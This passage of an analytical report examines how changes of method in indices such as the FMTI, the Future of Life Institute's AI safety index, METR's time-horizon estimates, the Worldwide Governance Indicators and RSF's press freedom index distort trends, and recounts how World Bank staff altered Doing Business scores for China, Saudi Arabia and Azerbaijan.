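Two of the six companies account for all of the remaining gain. AI21 Labs is 41 points above its 2023 score and Amazon is 27 above, while the other four are on average 6 points below. OpenAI fell from 48 to 35 between 2023 and 2025 and Meta fell from 54 to 31, which moved them from the top two places among the six to the bottom two. The evidence of real decline is stronger for these two than for the industry as a whole. In 2023 the FMTI team had to find all the evidence itself, but in 2025 both companies wrote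 their own reports, which normally raises a score. Harder questions may still explain some of the drop.

### How far the safety grades moved

The method of the Future of Life Institute's index changed much less. The Summer 2026 edition kept all 35 indicators from December 2025 and added two. The institute says it keeps its indicators largely stable so that the index can track how each company's practices develop. The numbers of companies and reviewers have been less stable. The index has grown by one company per edition, from six in 2024 to nine, and the panel has gone from seven reviewers to six, then eight, then back to seven.

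The table sets the December scores, which the Future of Life Institute still publishes, beside those of July.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) | −0.11 |
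| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 |

The average score fell from 1.56 to 1.27, partly because Mistral joined in July with a score of 0.33. For the eight companies in both editions, the average fell from 1.56 to 1.39, and xAI and DeepSeek account for about four fifths of that fall.

OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C, which the institute's scorecard marks with a downward arrow, but its underlying score fell by only 0.03. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as much and Alibaba Cloud's nearly four times as much, yet neither has an arrow because neither crossed a grade boundary. (In one passage of its report, the institute still gives OpenAI's 2.28 a C+.) On a panel of this size, two or three changed grades would be enough to produce OpenAI's drop. If four reviewers grade a domain and one of them lowers a company from a B to a B−, the company's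 overall score falls by 0.0125.

The ranks are also misleading. The institute reports that Meta improved from sixth place to fourth. Meta's score did rise, but its old score of 1.10 would have put it fourth anyway, because xAI and Z.ai, which had ranked just above it, both fell below that mark.

### Why did xAI fall so far?

Both new indicators belong to the Current Harms domain. One records serious incidents involving a company's products and the company's response, and the other covers military use of its AI. xAI looks vulnerable on both. Reviewers cited reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to create sexualised images of minors, and the company has committed to military work "without ideological constraints".

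The new Current Harms indicators cannot be the main cause of xAI's 0.52-point fall. xAI already had an F in that domain in December, before the indicators existed. An F means a domain average below 0.7, the value of a D−, so even a drop to zero would have lowered the overall score, which averages six domains, by less than 0.12. At least three quarters of the fall therefore came from domains whose lists of indicators had not changed. Among these, xAI went from a D to an F in governance and accountability, from a C to a D in information sharing, and down one step each in risk assessment and safety frameworks.

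The new indicators did not lower grades across the industry either. In Current Harms, four of the eight returning companies had better grades in July than in December, and only Meta and DeepSeek had worse ones.

A missing survey response is a more plausible explanation for the fall in xAI's grades. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not return the institute's questionnaire. Returning it is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. Whistleblowing is the subject of 16 of its 35 questions and of three of the four governance indicators. So xAI stopped supplying evidence in the two domains where its grades fell most. Meta, by contrast, skipped the questionnaire in December and returned it in July, and its grades rose from a D− to a D+ in information sharing and from a D to a D+ in governance. Five companies answered each time, so the total does not show that the group changed.

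As with the FMTI, refusing to answer makes a company less open, but it is weaker evidence that xAI treats its whistleblowers worse than it did in December. The reviewers also had substantive complaints, including that xAI has no significant visible safety team and no procedure linking a failed safety test to a release decision. But the institute does not claim that xAI had such a procedure in December.

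DeepSeek is harder to explain. It answered neither survey and had no published safety framework at either date, yet it lost more than xAI. Part of the reason may be that reviewers treat missing evidence differently. The Future of Life Institute reports that its panel disagreed about governance at companies such as DeepSeek. Some reviewers found almost nothing to evaluate, while others pointed out that there were no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. With so little evidence, a company's grade depends heavily on who is reviewing it. Between December and July, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left the panel and Robert Trager joined, so six of the seven July reviewers had also served in December. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders cannot check whether those six also marked DeepSeek down.

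The same problem affects risk assessment grades across the industry. The six indicators stayed the same, but six of the eight returning companies got lower grades, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which both fell from a B to a C+. Testing may have got worse, or practices that seemed adequate in December may have seemed inadequate for the more capable models of 2026. The evidence had also changed, because the institute had rewritten two survey questions to ask about each outside tester's financial and other ties to the company. The reviewers then criticised testers whom the developers had paid. They had raised that objection in December too, but now had more evidence for it.

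### Weaker promises, higher grades

In July, Iowa Public Radio carried a story reporting that leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers did find that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do.

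Yet most grades held or rose in the safety frameworks domain, which covers the documents containing those promises. Anthropic rose from a C+ to a B− and Meta from a D+ to a C−, while OpenAI stayed at C+. Only Google DeepMind fell, from a C+ to a C. Anthropic's grade rose even though one reviewer wrote in the same edition that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

A safety framework can improve in some ways and still lose a promise. The newer frameworks are longer and more detailed, and Anthropic's provides for outside checks on whether the company follows it. Since the indicators have no fixed weights, a reviewer can count those gains more heavily than the lost promise. But someone who saw only the grades would conclude that these policies had improved, and would miss the lost promise, which made the news. As with OpenAI's cloud provider, comparing two documents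 proves the change.

The headline of the news agency story in Digital Journal said that the industry "falls short on safety", which is a claim about the level of the scores, not their trend. No company scored above a C+, so the headline does not depend on changes between editions.

### When governments climb

Governments also treat their ranks as a record of progress. When Oxford Insights replaced the indicators of its Government AI Readiness Index for the 2025 edition, it also changed the pillars that group them. According to UCLA, the 2024 edition measured how ready governments were to use AI in delivering public services, and gave equal weight to three pillars: government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. The 2025 edition has six pillars: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience.

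Oxford Insights disclosed that it had a new methodology and presented it as a fuller and more forward-looking picture of readiness. The 2025 scores may therefore be better measurements, but the disclosure does not show how a government's rank would have moved under the old method.

Several governments and news outlets compared the two editions. *+14 spots in a year* (2025), from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, presents the country's climb to 40th place as a sign of steady progress towards leadership in technology. Digital Watch attributed Kazakhstan's climb to 60th place to better policies. Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness* reports that Egypt advanced from 65th of 188 countries to 51st of 195.

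Egypt's rise in the ranking is weak evidence of real improvement. Its score went from 55.6 to 57.5, which moved it up 14 places. It earned a perfect 100 for policy capacity, a pillar that did not exist under that name a year earlier. The old index took a third of each country's score from its technology sector, while none of the six new pillars is devoted to that sector alone. A country with ambitious policies and a small technology industry would probably gain from this change without doing anything new. Egypt, Ukraine and Kazakhstan may have improved too, but only recalculating the 2024 ranking under the new method could show by how much.

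Another index of governments changed its method after its first edition. The AGILE Index, which rates countries on their governance of AI, first came out in February 2024 and covered 14 countries. *AGILE Index 2025* (2025) describes that edition as having established a "comparable baseline framework". In the same passage, it reports that its producers have since refined the method and widened the range of data, with details in an appendix.

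## How can a method be changed without losing the trend?

A producer can change its method and keep the trend if it measures how much the change affects scores, usually by scoring one year under both methods. It can also keep some questions unchanged, or rescore earlier years under the new rules. Rescoring gives the most consistent series, but for AI companies it is often impossible because the old evidence no longer exists.

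An index's method has to change eventually. Alfaro and colleagues, who reviewed Doing Business for the World Bank, wrote that improvement "is always necessary" because economies evolve. They also warned that adding, altering or dropping an indicator may break the series, and that the resulting jumps in score and rank are hard to explain. The Bank could not always repair a break afterwards, because nobody had collected the data the new method needed for earlier years. It revised the method for Paying Taxes alone nine times, at six different points.

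The panel found no overall framework for deciding which indicators the Bank added, modified or dropped. It said some topics had lost their internal consistency as outside interests and petitions shifted, citing the floor under tax rates as an example. A written framework would give a producer grounds for refusing some method breaks, though it would not rule them out.

### Scoring one year twice

Suppose an index gives a company 60 in year 1. The producer then rewrites the questions, and the company scores 42 in year 2. The producer also scores year 1 under the new questions, which makes year 1 an overlap edition, and the company gets 45. The company's score therefore fell by 3 points on the same questions, and the other 15 points of the apparent 18-point fall come from the change in method.

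| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 60 | not scored |
| New method | 45 | 42 |
| Linked by difference | 60 | 57 |
| Linked by ratio | 60 | 56 |

The fall from 60 to 45 comes from the change in method, since both scores describe the same year. The like-for-like change is the 3-point fall from 45 to 42, which reflects the company's conduct because both scores use the same questions.

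A producer that wants one continuous series can link the two methods by difference or by ratio. Linking by difference adds back the 15 points that the new method took off in year 1, which turns 42 into 57. Linking by ratio multiplies by 60/45, the old score divided by the new one in year 1, which turns 42 into 56. The first assumes that the new questions always lower the company's score by 15 points, and the second assumes that they always lower it by a quarter. The two results are close when the score changes little, but they can differ widely when it changes a lot. If the company had improved to 81 in year 2, linking by difference would give 96 and linking by ratio would give 108, which is above the scale's maximum of 100.

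Both linked figures estimate a score that nobody measured, on the assumption that scores on the old questions would have moved in step with scores on the new ones. If the company lost its three points on something the old method did not cover, its score under the old method would have stayed at 60. The like-for-like change of −3 does not depend on this assumption.

A producer also has to link each company's scores separately. If a second company scored 60 under the old method and 59 under the new one for year 1, the new method would lower the two companies' scores by 8 points on average. Adding 8 points to the first company's 42, instead of its own 15, would give 50, and the series would show a 10-point fall instead of a 3-point one. Companies that join after the overlap year have no old score to link to.

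At each major change to Doing Business, the World Bank scored one year's data with both the old and new methods, so outsiders can link Chile's scores across the changes. Adding up the score differences that come from changes in recorded conditions gives Chile about 73.2 on the 2014 method, compared with the 70.4 it received on the 2017 method. This calculation needs three links for three years of changes, and an error in any link carries into every later figure.

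The main drawback of an overlap is the extra labour. For the FMTI's 2025 edition, it would have meant scoring 13 companies on the 91 old indicators that the team had changed or dropped. That is 1,183 more decisions, each made by two people, in a project that already took the team a year.

A pilot spreads that work out. The producer asks its new questions for one edition without counting the answers, so the overlap already exists when the questions enter the score in the next edition. In 2008, the Bank's own evaluators recommended that it pilot changes before they affected the rankings, and management accepted this in principle.

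### Keeping some questions the same

A frozen core is a set of indicators that the producer promises not to change, with its own score. The producer can revise everything else, and readers can follow the trend in the core score. This adds little work, since the team scores those indicators anyway.

A core of unchanged indicators works only if it is large enough. With nine yes-or-no indicators, the number the FMTI kept in its rewrite, one changed answer moves the core score by about 11 points out of 100. With 30 indicators, it moves the score by about 3. The producer also has to freeze the wording, the passing standard and the way it gathers evidence.

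Even a well-maintained core of questions becomes less useful over time. Once nearly every company passes a question, that question can only show decline. Questions also become less relevant. Wan and colleagues note that developers now rely less on text from the internet and more on newer ways of generating training data, so a core written in 2023 would cover a shrinking part of their work.

The Future of Life Institute nearly had a frozen core of indicators in July 2026, when it kept its December indicators and added only two, both on current harms. But its reviewers give one grade for a whole domain, so nobody can separate the effect of the new indicators from the rest of the grade. The institute could have solved this by asking reviewers for a second grade in that domain, based only on the seven older indicators.

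### Recalculating the past

Backcasting applies the new method to earlier editions, so every year in the series follows the same rules. The World Bank did this in December 2025 for its Worldwide Governance Indicators (WGI), which combine surveys and expert assessments into six measures of how people perceive governance in more than 200 economies. Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* that the team added three data sources, removed three, dropped 27 political indicators and changed the formula that combines the rest. It then recalculated every year back to 1996.

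Two of the changes were meant to make trends easier to read. The revised formula lets the global average move over time, so the scores can show a worldwide improvement or decline. The team also introduced a 0 to 100 scale anchored to fixed benchmark countries, so its end points don't shift when the best or worst performer changes.

The team could go back almost thirty years because it draws all its data from 35 outside sources and still had their past figures. It also published an overlap for 2023, which separates the effect of the new selection of sources and indicators from that of the new formula. It releases data and code with each edition so that others can repeat the calculation.

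However, backcasting changes scores that have already been published. Someone who quoted a country's 2015 score may no longer find that number in the current series, so a producer needs to keep the old figures available. The Bank did not do this with Doing Business, so Sandefur and Wadhwa had to recover Chile's official ranks from old reports.

The new method also applies present-day judgements to past years. The team dropped the 15 of 27 political indicators that concerned freedom of association and assembly from every year, because it found the research linking them to economic outcomes too limited. Jiang and colleagues respond that the two affected measures correlate at 0.99 with and without the dropped indicators. That is reassuring about countries' general standing but much less so about trends. Scores that correlate at 0.99 still typically differ by about 0.14 standard deviations, since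 √(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 0.14. Countries also differ from one another far more than any one of them changes in a year, so a government could ban independent unions while leaving the press alone, and the correlation would barely change.

Backcasting also cannot supply evidence that never existed. The WGI used 11 sources in 1996 and uses 35 now. Jiang and colleagues argue that their statistical model still keeps the years comparable, and that the added sources make later estimates more precise.

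### Rescoring old AI models

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, faced the same problem when it had to replace part of a test while people were following the trend in its results. The test estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The time horizon is not a composite index and does not grade companies.

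By January 2026, METR's original set of 170 tasks had too few long ones to measure the strongest models well. According to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR removed 15 of the tasks, updated 53, left 102 unchanged and added 73, for a total of 228. This raised the number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR then retested 14 older models and published both the old and new estimates.

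| Model | Old tasks (minutes) | New tasks (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR's new tasks lowered the estimates for the oldest models and raised them for the newest, so progress looks faster. For models released since 2023, the time horizon doubles every 131 days on the new tasks, compared with 165 days on the old ones. Most of the new estimates lie within the old margins of error, which were very wide. METR concluded that the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty, so that it is now estimating a slightly different quantity. It decided that the better test justified this change. It published both versions, so readers can judge for themselves.

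METR had also moved its tests to different software, so it tested the effects of the two changes separately. It ran five models on the old tasks under both the old and the new software, and three models on the new tasks under both. On the old tasks, some results changed noticeably, with o3 falling from 94 minutes to 78 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rising from 122 to 164. On the new tasks, no model's result changed by more than three minutes. METR attributes a relatively small share of the overall change to the software.

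METR's long-run trend is weaker evidence because it combines old and new estimates without adjustment. METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it joined their old estimates to the new ones in what it calls a "stitched" trend, and found the same doubling time as before, about 196 days. The estimated time horizons of both versions of GPT-4, the oldest models it did retest, fell by a third or more. If the estimates for the three earlier models would have fallen similarly, the long-run trend on the new tasks is steeper than the stitched one.

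### Why a safety index is harder to backcast

METR had estimates for 33 models on the old tasks and could not, or chose not to, re-estimate 19 of them on the new ones. Companies had withdrawn some from public use. The three oldest would have needed substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools, and others were too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. METR tested two models, an early version of GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1-preview, on the new tasks before they became unavailable. The models that a producer can still test years later are therefore not a random sample of those it once scored.

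An index of company conduct has even less to go back to, because much of its evidence exists only if someone asked for it at the time. The FMTI's 2025 edition asks for a company's organisation chart, which companies had no reason to include in their 2024 reports. The team could ask today how a company was structured in 2024, but the company would be answering from memory and would now know what earns the point. The same problem affects comparisons between the 2023 and 2024 editions, since nobody can know what developers would have disclosed if the team had asked them in 2023.

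Evidence that was public at the time can also become unavailable. Companies replace their policies and web pages, and a safety benchmark released in 2026 cannot be run on a model withdrawn in 2025. Hindsight is a further obstacle when experts give the grades, as they do for the Future of Life Institute, because a reviewer who grades 2024 evidence in 2026 knows which promises the companies later dropped.

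An index producer can rarely score companies as they were last year on this year's questions, but it can keep asking last year's questions for one more edition, while companies can still answer them. It can also store a copy of every document it relies on, so that it can apply at least some future questions to those documents.

### Starting a new series

If a producer can't score any year with both the old and new methods, it can end the old series, start a new one and tell readers not to compare the two. This gives up the existing trend, which may be worthwhile if the old scores could not support one anyway.

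Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, changed the method of its Corruption Perceptions Index in 2012. The index combines outside assessments of how corrupt each country's public sector appears to be, and it had previously converted each source into a ranking of countries. *Corruption Perceptions Index 2012 Statistical Assessment* (Saisana and Saltelli, 2012) explains that this discarded the size of the gaps between countries. Three countries that a source rated 9, 8 and 2 would have come out the same as three rated 9, 3 and 2. A country's result could also change because others moved past it.

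The new method keeps the distances between countries:

standardised score = 45 + 20 × (x − mean) / standard deviation

Here x is the country's rating from one source, and the mean and standard deviation describe that source's ratings across all countries. If the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2, a country rated 7 gets 65. If the source raises it to 8 the following year, it gets 75. The country's overall score is the average across its sources. Transparency International said that a change in a source's raw rating would now change the rescaled score directly, regardless of how other countries did. That holds only if the mean and standard deviation stay fixed between editions. If the producer recalculated them every year, a worldwide improvement would not show in the scores.

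Transparency International also moved from a 0–10 scale to a 0–100 one, which made the break visible, and invited Saisana and Saltelli, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, to audit the new method. The centre bases such audits on the OECD's 2008 handbook on composite indicators. The auditors reran the index with different ways of rescaling the sources and filling in missing data. Of the 176 countries, 52 kept the same rank, and 94% moved by fewer than five places. The audit tested how robust the new index is but did not measure the size of the break. According to Transparency International's *Short Methodology Note*, the 2025 edition still uses the new method of averaging standardised scores.

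Reporters Without Borders (RSF) had less success preserving the trend in its World Press Freedom Index. For the 2022 edition, it worked with seven outside experts to write a new definition of press freedom, a questionnaire of 123 questions and five new indicators covering politics, law, economics, society and security. RSF (2022) warned readers to take care when comparing the results with those of 2021. But its announcement offered no 2021 scores under the new method, so readers who wanted a trend had only scores from two different methods.

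Many news outlets compared the two years anyway. Press Gazette's *World Press Freedom Index 2022* (2022) repeated the warning but still gave the comparison "to give some context". Asia-Plus' *Tajikistan climbs 10 notches in World Press Freedom Index* (2022) reported that the country had improved from 162nd to 152nd, although its score had fallen from 44.48 to 40.26. Because the method was new, neither the change in rank nor the change in score shows whether Tajik journalists had become freer. The Tashkent Times attributed Uzbekistan's rise to the new method, and Catherine Putz's article on the 2022 index in The Diplomat was headlined "No, Press Freedoms Have Not Improved in Central Asia".

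RSF itself later compared scores from before and after its 2022 redesign. RSF (2026) announced that the average score was the lowest in 25 years, and that 52.2% of countries were now in its two worst categories, up from 13.7% in 2002. The announcement does not mention the redesign. According to Wikipedia's *World Press Freedom Index* article, RSF also moved the thresholds between its categories in 2022. CBS News' *Press freedom worldwide is at lowest level in 25 years* led with the 25-year low.

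Press freedom may well have declined that much, but comparisons within the new series are firmer evidence. Between 2025 and 2026, for example, the legal indicator worsened in 110 of 180 countries. RSF reports that Hong Kong has lost 122 places in 25 years and now stands 140th. But it was already 148th in 2022, so the whole net fall had happened by the edition that introduced the new method. Beijing's crackdown was real, but readers cannot separate its effect from that of the new method using the published ranks.

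### Version numbers and advance notice

A version number is an easy way to tell readers which scores they can compare. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists versions 1.0 and 1.1 of its estimates separately and links to the code and raw data. If RSF had labelled its scores this way, a chart from 2002 to 2026 would show at least three versions, because RSF introduced a new method in 2013 and replaced it in 2022, according to Wikipedia. The number needs a change log that states what the producer changed, why, and how much each change moved the scores, because without the size of each effect the log only warns readers against comparing versions.

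A producer can also make breaks rarer by revising on a fixed schedule. It might keep one method for three editions, announce the changes for the fourth one edition ahead, and pilot the new questions in the meantime. Readers then face one break instead of several, and companies know which records to keep. The producer also commits to the changes before it sees the results, which would have addressed Sandefur and Wadhwa's objection that Doing Business staff could see whom a proposed indicator would help.

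An index that keeps the same method for three editions will lag behind its subject, because AI changes quickly. A producer can reduce the lag by publishing results on urgent new topics without counting them in the score until the next revision. Announcing changes early also gives companies time to prepare for the exact questions, whether by improving their conduct or by learning how to score well without improving it.

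The World Bank gave users only partial notice of the WGI revision. According to its *Project updates*, the Bank convened an advisory committee in February 2025 to review the index's sources, six dimensions and statistical method, and held a workshop on the sources in March. Users had ten months' warning of the review, but not of its result. Jiang and colleagues state that the review of political indicators and the new 0–100 scale came from the Bank's own team, not the committee's deliberations.

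The closer to publication people change a method, the more they can know about who will gain or lose. In Doing Business, a last-minute change to the method lowered Azerbaijan's score.

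## How were the World Bank's Doing Business scores altered?

World Bank staff altered some Doing Business scores by hand, and later said the Bank's managers had pressured them to do so. In the 2018 edition they changed three Chinese data points, which kept China in 78th place when it would otherwise have fallen to 85th. In the 2020 edition they raised Saudi Arabia's score so that it overtook Jordan as the most improved country, and they withheld credit for three reforms in Azerbaijan. Staff made these changes to produce a result that somebody wanted for a particular country, whereas the method changes that moved Chile's rank applied the same new questions to every country.

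The fullest account is *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), written by WilmerHale, a law firm that the Bank hired in January 2021. The lawyers collected about five million documents, reviewed the 80,000 that seemed most relevant and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. Some evidence may already have been lost, because the Bank deletes the contents of staff phones when employees leave or change devices. The Bank's own reviews had already found the irregularities, so the lawyers investigated who had wanted the changes and why staff had gone along with them, and did not recheck the data. Kristalina Georgieva and Simeon Djankov, the two officials they criticise most heavily, dispute important parts of the account.

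### China's rank in October 2017

The Bank prepared the 2018 edition of Doing Business during 2017, since each edition is dated a year ahead. It was also negotiating an increase in its capital, the money that member governments put in, and a new division of ownership among them. China was among the countries uneasy about how the Bank would recalculate the shares. Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive and second-ranking official, told the investigators that the Bank would be in "very deep trouble" if the capital campaign missed its goals.

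Senior Chinese officials had complained since May that their country's rank of 78 did not reflect its reforms. Jim Yong Kim, the Bank's president, replied that the method might need updating but that China should concentrate on reforms that would raise its rank under the current one. He said he gave every country that complained the same answer. Chinese officials and the Bank were in contact more often in the weeks before publication. On 14 October a senior Chinese official had dinner with Georgieva and called her "the responsible person" for making sure that the report acknowledged China's reforms.

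By then, the results showed that China's score had improved but its rank had dropped from 78 to 85, because countries near it had improved more. The senior director whose department produced the index explained this to one of Kim's aides, who had complained that China was not "coming out OK". Romer's *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* identifies the director as Shanta Devarajan, who publicly defended the index's changes of method a few months later. On 16 October a manager approved the finished report for printing, with China at 85.

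The next day Kim's chief of staff and another aide met Devarajan and the managers of the index. They discussed adding data from Hong Kong or Taiwan to China's. The index scored the two separately, and they ranked 5th and 15th in the draft. A manager recalled telling the aides that China's data were accurate and that the Bank should publish them as they stood. The aides asked for a simulation anyway. With Hong Kong included, China would have ranked 70th. An aide then asked about adding Macao, but the team had never collected data there. Devarajan approved the Hong Kong version, and the aide told the team to hold the report because the matter was "still under discussion".

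According to Machen and colleagues, Georgieva told the managers on the afternoon of 18 October that she was now overseeing the issue. She ruled out Hong Kong for political reasons. A manager suggested scoring each large country by the better of its two surveyed cities (Beijing and Shanghai for China) instead of by their weighted average, and Georgieva asked for a simulation of that too. The next day, Devarajan wrote to her that the change would also lift China's competitors. He recommended going back to the real numbers and fully explaining why China had slipped despite its progress. Romer thinks the staff may have proposed the idea as passive resistance, knowing that a change that helped many countries would do little for China's rank.

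| Option | China's rank | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The finished report | 85 | Held back from the printer |
| Add Hong Kong | 70 | Rejected by Georgieva |
| Add Hong Kong and Macao | Not calculated | No data for Macao |
| Use only the better-scoring city | No useful gain | Dropped, because competitors would gain too |
| Change three Chinese data points | 78 | Published |

Later on 19 October, one of the managers learned that Georgieva had asked Djankov, her adviser and a co-founder of Doing Business, to see the report through to publication. Djankov and the managers stopped looking for a new formula, which would have applied to every country, and looked instead for individual Chinese figures they could raise.

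One manager told the investigators that the team looked for data points where some "reasonable question" could justify a change and where the change would do the "least damage" to other data. A Chinese law on secured transactions, which cover loans backed by collateral, met both conditions. The team had given the law partial credit and now gave it more. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, so the higher score had some support. The law was unique to China, so no other country's score would have to change. The other two alterations were in Starting a Business and Paying Taxes and included shorter estimates of the time a firm needs to comply with the rules.

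China's score rose from 64.5 to 65.3, according to figures from the Bank's later review reported by the Lokmat Times. The 0.8-point increase raised its rank by seven places. The managers sent the changes to Djankov, who replied, "Excellent work. Please go ahead with report publication." On 20 October Devarajan told Georgieva that he could "live with" the solution. He recalled that she thanked him for doing his "bit for multilateralism", which he took to mean not angering China during the capital negotiations. On the weekend before publication, Georgieva went to a manager's home to collect a printed copy of the report and thanked the manager for helping to "resolve the problem". She told the investigators that she had never visited that employee's home before and could not recall why she had not had the copy delivered to her office.

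An outsider would have struggled to notice these changes. Anyone recalculating China's score from the Bank's data would have got 65.3, because the altered figures were already in the tables. Even the original questionnaires would have shown only that experts disagreed about the secured transactions law. Morck and Shou, the outside auditors who recalculated Doing Business scores in 2018, stopped at the 2017 edition. Romer wrote in January 2018 that he had seen no sign of manipulation, eleven weeks after the altered edition came out.

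The order of events is the best evidence that these changes were not ordinary judgement calls. The team had already assessed the Chinese law and settled on a score, and it reopened the question only because of China's rank. The Bank's own economists reached a similar view in a December 2020 review, which found that neither the index's method nor any new information justified the late changes. Justin Sandefur quotes the review in the Center for Global Development's *The Data Manipulation Scandal*.

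### Saudi Arabia, Jordan and Azerbaijan

By the summer of 2019 Djankov was running the department that produced the index. Its August draft of the "top improvers", the countries that had made the most progress that year, put Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. In September, according to Machen and colleagues, Djankov told the team to find a way to move Jordan out of first place. One manager recalled that Djankov's reason was that Jordan was under economic and social strain, so a report naming it the top reformer would not be credible.

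Djankov first sent a member of the team to Jordan to check whether its reforms were genuine. They were, so the team looked for ways to raise Saudi Arabia's score instead. On 30 September it added a point to the Saudi legal rights checklist, for the treatment of debts, and cut its estimate of the time firms needed to comply with a new value added tax. The extra point counted towards the Getting Credit topic, which had 20 points in all, so it added 5 to the country's topic score and 0.5 to its overall score. Because the United Arab Emirates had a similar tax, the team had to adjust its figure too, a side effect that the managers had avoided with China.

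Saudi Arabia ranked as the most improved economy in the world. Sandefur points out that the Bank launched the ranking just before an investment conference in Riyadh, a year after the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi had damaged the Saudi government's reputation.

Djankov suspected that Azerbaijan's government was influencing the lawyers and other local experts who answered the Bank's questionnaires. Bank staff told Alfaro and colleagues, the external panel that reviewed Doing Business, that they believed officials in several countries had instructed such contributors how to respond, though the panel knew of no publicly documented case. When the team rechecked Azerbaijan's data, it confirmed most of the reforms. The final report still left out three, which lowered Azerbaijan's score by nearly two points and took it off the list of top improvers. Several employees told the investigators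 that Djankov seemed to be personally hostile to the country.

A change of method lowered Azerbaijan's score further. A team member had proposed a new way of scoring Protecting Minority Investors. The team would usually have consulted member countries about such a change and introduced it in a later edition. After learning that it would reduce Azerbaijan's score, Djankov ordered the team to apply it at once, and it took effect a few weeks later. The change also lowered the scores of many other countries not involved in the dispute. Djankov told the investigators that it made the report more accurate, but admitted that he may have been wrong to skip the consultation.

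The new scoring rule may well have been better. In the World Bank's *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), an internal audit, the Bank's management called the rule technically sound and said the team had applied it consistently to every country. Only the timing and the reason for it were irregular, so someone who read only the method notes would have seen a reasonable improvement.

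The Bank corrected the data in December 2020, and Udayavani, an Indian newspaper, reported the new ranks.

| Country and edition | Published rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 | 78 | 85 |
| Saudi Arabia, 2020 | 62 | 63 |
| United Arab Emirates, 2020 | 16 | 16 |
| Azerbaijan, 2020 | 34 | 28 |

When the World Bank corrected the altered data, Saudi Arabia fell only one place overall but lost the title of top improver, and Azerbaijan moved into the top ten improvers, according to BloombergQuint's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data*. Small alterations can therefore distort a ranking of yearly changes more than a ranking of overall scores, because the yearly changes are themselves small.

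### Pressure without an order

Machen and colleagues found no evidence that Kim directly ordered anyone to falsify China's data. Kim confirmed that he had asked his staff to find out where China was ranking. He suggested that they might have mistaken his wish to be informed for an instruction to improve the rank, but he also thought it unlikely that they had acted on their own. One of his top aides said that he would not have discussed changing the method on his own initiative, and that the direction would have come from either Kim or the chief of staff, though he could not remember which. The investigators concluded that the aides probably acted to get the result they believed Kim wanted.

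They also asked readers not to infer that Chinese or other government officials had behaved improperly, since governments often had a keen and legitimate interest in their ranks. Romer was harsher, telling Bloomberg, in an article carried by the Daily Maverick, that China had often pressed Bank staff to alter draft reports. The two accounts largely agree on the facts. Chinese officials did lobby hard, and a government that thinks its score is wrong has every right to complain. The Bank's managers then turned the complaint into instructions to the scoring staff.

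They could do so because they saw the results early. The department circulated the draft and its data tables widely within the Bank for comment, and the president's office had the final ranks 20 days before publication. Circulating the draft was reasonable because country specialists could spot mistakes, but it also showed anyone with an interest in a country's rank how far it was from the rank they wanted.

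The internal auditors counted 112 changes made to the data for the 2018, 2019 and 2020 editions after circulation. None had documented approval from management above the team. Most were made in response to comments or during the team's own final checks. Nine had no adequately documented reason, and staff later reported these same nine as irregular.

The team's ordinary checks did not stop the irregular changes. Every figure was supposed to pass three reviewers, and five of the nine changes did, but review is a weak check when the reviewers are under the same pressure as the person making the change. Eleven people, including analysts and IT support staff, could also unlock a country's data after the draft had gone out, and the software neither alerted management nor kept a record when they did.

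### Unwritten rules and frightened staff

Many of the index's rules were unwritten. Employees told the investigators that the late change to Protecting Minority Investors broke a policy against announcing and applying a new method in the same cycle, but none of them could produce a written version. Djankov justified leaving out Azerbaijan's reforms by citing the "Uzbekistan Protocol", an unwritten rule that allowed the team to hold back credit for suspect reforms. Others on the team did not recognise it as an established principle, and one manager recalled that several senior officials had jointly decided to freeze Uzbekistan's data. Without written rules, nobody could settle who was right, and a junior employee who wanted to object had no text to cite.

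Staff also feared what would happen if they objected. For the 2018 edition, they understood that the instructions came from the top of the Bank and thought they could lose their jobs for challenging the president or the chief executive. By the 2020 edition they were working under Djankov, who had threatened at a team meeting that he had connections in the Bank's ethics office and would find out if anyone complained. Employees accused him of managing "by terror and intimidation". They said he offered promotions to managers who complied, and they attributed demotions to their own refusals.

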